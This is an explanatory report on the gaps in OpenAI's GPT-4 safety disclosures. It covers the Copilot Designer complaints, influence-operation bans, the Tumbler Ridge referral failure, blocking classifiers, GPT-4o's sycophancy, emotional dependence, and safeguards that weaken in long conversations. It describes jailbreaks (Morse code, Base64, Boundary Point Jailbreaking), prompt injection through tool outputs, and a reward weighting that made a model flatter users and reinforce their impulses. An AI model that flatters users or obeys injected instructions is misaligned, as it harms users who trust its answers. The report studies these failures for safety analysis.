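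In March 2024, Jones complained more broadly about Copilot Designer to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wrote that the tool sometimes added sexualised images of women when the user had asked only for a car accident. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones thought the core problem was in DALL·E 3. But he said ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful images, because OpenAI and Microsoft had put different safeguards around the model.

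His comparison was informal and he gave no failure rates, but it fits OpenAI's warning that its own testers could get different results from DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT and through the API because the safeguards sometimes differed. A developer's safety tests of one product may therefore reveal little about another company's product built on the same model. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the whistleblower support organisation AIWI, adds that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but that some users who tried requests like his could no longer get such images.

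Jones also found a gap in ChatGPT's safeguards, and OpenAI thanked him for it in the amended GPT-4 system card. In some circumstances, GPT-4 let users create images by making requests in Morse code that it refused in English. This looks like the same weakness that Wei and colleagues had found with Base64. OpenAI did not say what the images showed or whether the classifier at the end would have stopped a harmful one, so the case shows that one layer failed but not that the whole system did.

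### What OpenAI's threat reports show

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has banned for covert propaganda, fraud and hacking. Refusals could hardly have prevented some of this misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote social media comments saying that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many people hold that view, and a model has no good reason to refuse to write it. The problem was that the comments were part of a covert campaign, which OpenAI could find only by looking at who was using the model and how.

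Bans have not reliably ended such campaigns. OpenAI described a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company banned the operation's accounts again a year later. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes was increasingly common. A company that sees only one step of an operation may not recognise it, and closing the accounts removes only one of the operators' tools.

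The limits were also clear in the case OpenAI called "Dark Clark", one of two in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* of October 2026. The Russian operators got around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia by disguising their location. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create propaganda. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of its rating scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. Monitoring exposed the operation only after it had become serious.

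Other campaigns achieved less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake research institute that seems to have reached only small audiences. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bans kept its audience small or the propaganda was unpersuasive.

All of these reports cover misuse that OpenAI caught, so they cannot show how much it missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the same limitation and cautions that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical. It would be more informative to know how long each operation used a model before the ban and how many operations outsiders discovered first.

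OpenAI has given itself wider powers to act. In 2023 its policies mostly described penalties for violations it discovered. A later version, *Usage Policies*, reserves the right to withhold access whenever OpenAI reasonably believes it necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. It also gives users a way to contest decisions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds a requirement that intermediaries who provide access to its models get approval. This could help with people who reach the models through someone else's account, whom OpenAI cannot easily identify or ban. The rule took effect on 20 November 2026, too recently to judge its effect.

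### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Monitoring had worked at some steps and failed at others.

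| Step | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged the account in June 2025 | Worked |
| Human review | Found a policy violation and banned the account | Worked |
| Referral to police | Decided that the case did not meet its threshold | Failure to act, by OpenAI's later criteria |
| Keeping the user out | Missed a second account until the shooter's name became public | Failure to detect |

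At the time, OpenAI referred cases to the police only if it saw "credible and imminent planning". It has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. British Columbia's premier called this "cold comfort" for the families, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

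O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter. She did not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review seems an obvious step when a threshold changes, because the company already considers the people behind those accounts a possible danger.

The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that in 2025 several OpenAI employees urged senior leaders to alert the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that its leadership had rejected the review team's advice. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the suit names chief executive Sam Altman among those who overruled the staff. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, better classifiers would not have helped,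 because the people reviewing the account had already recognised the danger.

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI declined the province's request for the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how clear the warning signs were, or whether ChatGPT answered safely. The province argues that one call to the police could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found and done.

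Calling the police more readily has drawbacks too. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution because of the risk of surveillance by companies and governments. A rough calculation also supports caution. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is planning violence, and a classifier flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. These rates are invented, but any search for something so rare has the same problem. Human reviewers have to narrow down the flags, and their threshold for reporting someone determines whom they miss and whom they wrongly report.

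A Florida case shows the whole process working. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in USA Today, says OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man who had described to ChatGPT his plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026. Officers checked that the woman was safe, learned that he was also harassing her directly, and arrested him that month. He later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. According to the report, OpenAI still rarely alerted the police on its own initiative.

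OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It would help to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many referrals were justified, and how many people who later became violent had been flagged but not reported. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

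The company is also connecting its monitoring more closely to the model's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) explains that ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse if the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. This uses some of the context that trained refusals don't take into account, but it requires closer attention to what users have said before.

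### Classifiers that block answers

Since 2025, in the subjects where one answer could do the most damage, OpenAI has relied less on punishing misuse afterwards. When it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it added a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor caught 305 of them (98.7%). OpenAI cautioned that the test did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

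OpenAI monitored ChatGPT agent, released that July, in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether their content was dangerous. This saved money because the more expensive model checked only a small share of traffic. In February 2026, OpenAI extended its strictest safeguards to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and offered fuller access to security professionals who verified their identity. OpenAI was again limiting access, now based on who the user was instead of their place on a waiting list.

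Anthropic has published the most complete measurements of such classifiers' benefits and drawbacks. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a Claude model, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. People had attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. That result therefore doesn't show that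 the later version, with its low refusal rate, was equally resistant. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge within a week, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Classifiers have since come to need less computing and refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers ran a lightweight check on all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. They reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. An average refusal rate like this can hide higher rates for particular users, such as the biologists whose harmless requests GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked.

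Checking one exchange at a time has not been enough to stop Boundary Point Jailbreaking. But the attack's automated search triggers a great many flags before it succeeds, and its developers recommended looking for that pattern across many requests. This is probably the best technical support for OpenAI's 2023 argument that monitoring should complement other safeguards, because account monitoring can detect an attack that a classifier misses in any single conversation. Such monitoring works only if the company acts on the flags in time and can recognise the same attacker across several accounts.

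## Which later problems did the admissions miss or understate?

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card does not mention that safeguards can weaken during long conversations, or that models can obey instructions hidden in the web pages or files they read. It mentions sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a footnote, and emotional attachment to chatbots only in a few words of advice to developers. Both sycophancy and emotional attachment proved far more serious than these brief remarks suggested.

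Some of the card's omissions are understandable, because OpenAI could not be expected to describe products it had not yet built. Most of the evidence on sycophancy and attachment concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and later combined with a lifelike voice and a memory of earlier chats. The GPT-4 released in March 2023 had neither feature.

| Later problem | What OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 card | Main source of evidence |
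|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Models may repeat a user's preferred answer, and this can worsen with scale | A GPT-4o update in April 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Developers should take care with tone and personality, and not imply that the model is human | GPT-4o, from 2024 |
| Users in crisis or with delusions | The model should not give self-harm advice; nothing on delusions | GPT-4o and GPT-5, in 2025 |
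| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | Nothing | ChatGPT, by August 2025 |
| Hidden instructions | Connected tools could help a user do harm; nothing on hostile text that the tools return | Products that let GPT-4 read outside text, from 2023 |

### Sycophancy

OpenAI had noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to go along with its users. Besides the footnote, OpenAI wrote in the card that the model was especially good at "following the lead" of a user by picking up subtle hints in a prompt. But that remark was about propaganda for autocratic governments, not personal advice. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy or describe any safeguard against it.

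On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model's sycophancy obvious. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) admits that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

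The cause lay in how OpenAI combined its reward signals. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer on several things, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form:

total reward = w₁ × (main reward) + w₂ × (user approval)

OpenAI wrote that the update had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to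 0.60.

The buttons were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and its early assessment was that changes that looked beneficial separately may have combined to cause the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but not whether the advice served them well.

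OpenAI had met a similar problem when training GPT-4 and used the rule-based reward model to correct it, but in the 2023 card it discussed the problem only in relation to refusals. OpenAI could have inferred by the same reasoning that raters and users might reward agreement too.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had just trained the model to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

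The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which was also the main concern of the 2023 system card. A sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions and are not trying to get round any rules. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality or honesty problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

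The rollback did not remove GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), published two months before the update, reports that GPT-4o and the tested models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral each validated users in more than half of their messages. Validation can be kind and appropriate, so these messages were not necessarily all sycophantic, but the finding suggests that the April update exaggerated a tendency that several companies' models already had.

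### Emotional dependence

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI urged developers to consider how changes to a model's "style, tone, or perceived personality" might affect users. It gave this advice in its discussion of overreliance, as a way to prevent dependency. OpenAI described mostly practical dependency, such as users losing skills, and did not discuss people treating the model as a friend or therapist.

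Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) had given a clearer warning in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which is in the card's list of references. They wrote that people might trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human, and gave the example of a chatbot telling an anxious person who asked for therapy that it was a fully qualified practitioner. They added that people can respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. They were unsure how likely serious harm was, but OpenAI could have told its readers about the risk.

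Seventeen months after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI warned in the GPT-4o system card that users might become emotionally dependent on the model. During early testing, it had seen people use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It thought that a humanlike voice might increase the risk and that a model which remembered personal details could encourage dependence. It wrote that lonely people might benefit, but that users might also feel less need for human company. This forecast was much better than the one in 2023, and GPT-4o was the model that later caused the most trouble.

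The company then studied the question with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, so that no person had to read them. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never had the emotional exchanges the classifiers looked for. Only about a tenth had them often, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations.

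The second part was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in a separate paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 they recruited completed the study. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic.

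By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. Those who spent the most time using ChatGPT reported more emotional dependence, more problematic use and less contact with other people. The effects of voice were more mixed than OpenAI had feared. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those who used text, although long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

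The link between heavy use and dependence does not prove that heavy use caused the dependence. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long people used ChatGPT, and people who were already struggling may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show how they would have felt without it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes one user whose companion, "Rui", existed only as long as GPT-4o did. Another said that using a new model was "like meeting a new person". OpenAI's 2023 advice about changes in personality fits this case well, but OpenAI had addressed it to outside developers and was itself the developer in this case.

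### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Their software sorted the posts into recurring topics, of which they analysed 86. For each topic, they fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major model releases:

share of posts on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

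Here β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of a release and γⱼ is the change in the line's slope from that date. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The slope of both lines increased at the release of GPT-4o.

This timing suggests that attachment was mainly a problem of GPT-4o and later products. It does not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, because OpenAI had introduced memory only weeks earlier. People were also posting about therapy and attachment by March 2023, so the behaviour was visible on a small scale when GPT-4 came out.

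The forum's concerns match the launch documents unevenly.

| What users posted about | Did OpenAI anticipate it at GPT-4's launch? |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and content rules | Yes |
| False or invented information | Yes |
| Privacy | Partly: it worried about the model identifying people, not about users confiding in it |
| Emotional support and therapy | Partly: it tested for self-harm advice and barred customers from offering health advice |
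| Attachment and companionship | Barely |
| Losing a familiar version | Only in its advice to developers about personality |

About 20% of the posts on emotional support that didn't also mention companionship described ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People who wrote about companionship were more likely to complain that the model had got worse. The two groups hardly overlapped, so a safeguard that suits someone looking for help with anxiety may not suit someone who considers ChatGPT a partner.

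The number of people who use a chatbot this way can also be a poor guide to how much it matters to them. Dai, Garcia and colleagues cite an OpenAI working paper that classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment.

The researchers also built a monitor to test whether someone could have spotted the trend as it happened. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophancy rollback. OpenAI had already named emotional reliance as a risk, so the alert would have been useful for showing that it was growing. The researchers also knew in hindsight which topic to watch. When the monitor used the topic description it had learned by March 2023, it raised no alert.

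Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. The study therefore shows what this forum's users thought worth discussing, but it cannot show how common emotional dependence was among all users.

### Users in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be affected. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one of these groups.

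The Australian Psychological Society calculated that these small percentages of 800 million weekly users amount to 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any product with so many users will have some who are in crisis, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who did not use it. OpenAI also cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method could alter the figures substantially. But at the scale OpenAI estimated, a model that handles even a small share of these conversations badly will fail many vulnerable people.

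OpenAI published the estimates along with the results of a GPT-5 update that more than 170 mental health experts had helped develop. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model before and after the update. A score of 1 means no answer broke OpenAI's rules.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
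| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August scores overstate how often GPT-5 mishandled conversations about delusions in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, as it did with its jailbreak tests for GPT-6. Another AI model graded the answers. The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so it ran them on that version later.

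Clinicians found a smaller improvement, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o. In difficult conversations, they judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, so about half to three fifths of the undesirable answers remained. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so often no single answer would be acceptable to all experts. Neither set of results shows whether users felt or fared better.

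### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a person first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

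OpenAI's tests for GPT-4 could not have revealed this. The company measured how often the model produced forbidden content by giving it prompts designed to elicit such content and classifying its responses. This kind of test measures how the model responds at the start of a conversation. Even if the safeguards stayed equally strong throughout, small risks would add up over many messages, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If failures are independent, a model that fails on 0.1% of risky messages has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 of them.

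OpenAI's admission is more worrying than this calculation because it means the failure rate itself can rise during a conversation. A test on single prompts would still measure 0.1% even if the rate had reached 5% by the two-hundredth message. To detect the rise, a tester has to ask the same kind of question at different points in realistic long conversations.

OpenAI did not explain why the safeguards weaken in long conversations or say which model first had the problem. One possible cause is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. If safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a model may learn to refuse in those but not in long ones. At launch, GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and ChatGPT did not yet remember earlier chats, so very long and intimate conversations may have become a serious risk only with later products. This is a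 gap in the 2023 card, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI knew about the weakness and left it out.

OpenAI has since started testing for this problem in long conversations. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another problem, where the warning signs appear in one conversation and the dangerous request in another. ChatGPT can now keep short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time and use them when a serious risk arises.

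In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on the default model were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% rise could mean an improvement from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as dangerous because of something the user never said.

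### The lawsuits

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025) notes that OpenAI's statement about long conversations followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its court reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

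Other families and users have brought similar cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court combined several of them into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

The claims in these cases are allegations, and they cannot show how often ChatGPT harms people or whether a different answer would have saved someone. They also mostly concern later models and products. But they give reason to question what the launch admissions achieved, because OpenAI published its warnings about GPT-4 in long technical documents that a teenager using ChatGPT, or a parent, was unlikely to read. OpenAI left much of the work of informing users to developers.

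### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

When a model reads a web page, an email or a file, it may find instructions that a stranger wrote for it. If the model follows them, it may leak the user's data or take an action the user didn't ask for. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user is the attacker.

OpenAI did discuss connected tools in the GPT-4 card. One tester linked the model to a search engine for scientific papers, web search, a chemical database and tools for planning and buying compounds. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found similar chemicals that the tester could buy. OpenAI warned that someone could repeat this with dangerous compounds. It also warned that if several banks relied on GPT-4 for advice, they might all make the same mistake at once.

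Those warnings cover harmful users and harmful interactions between systems. OpenAI did not consider that a tool might return text containing malicious instructions, although its own test included a paper-search tool that passed extracts from documents to GPT-4. Anyone who could get a document into that collection could have tried to use it to give the model instructions.

Unlike attachment to GPT-4o's personality, this problem affected GPT-4 itself, and OpenAI had good reason to foresee it. Willison had named the broader weakness "prompt injection" in September 2022, and OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, the same month it released GPT-4. Yet its researchers did not publish the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text from tools lowest, until 2024. Following all the advice in the 2023 card would have prepared a developer for hostile users and system messages,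 but not for hostile instructions in a web page.
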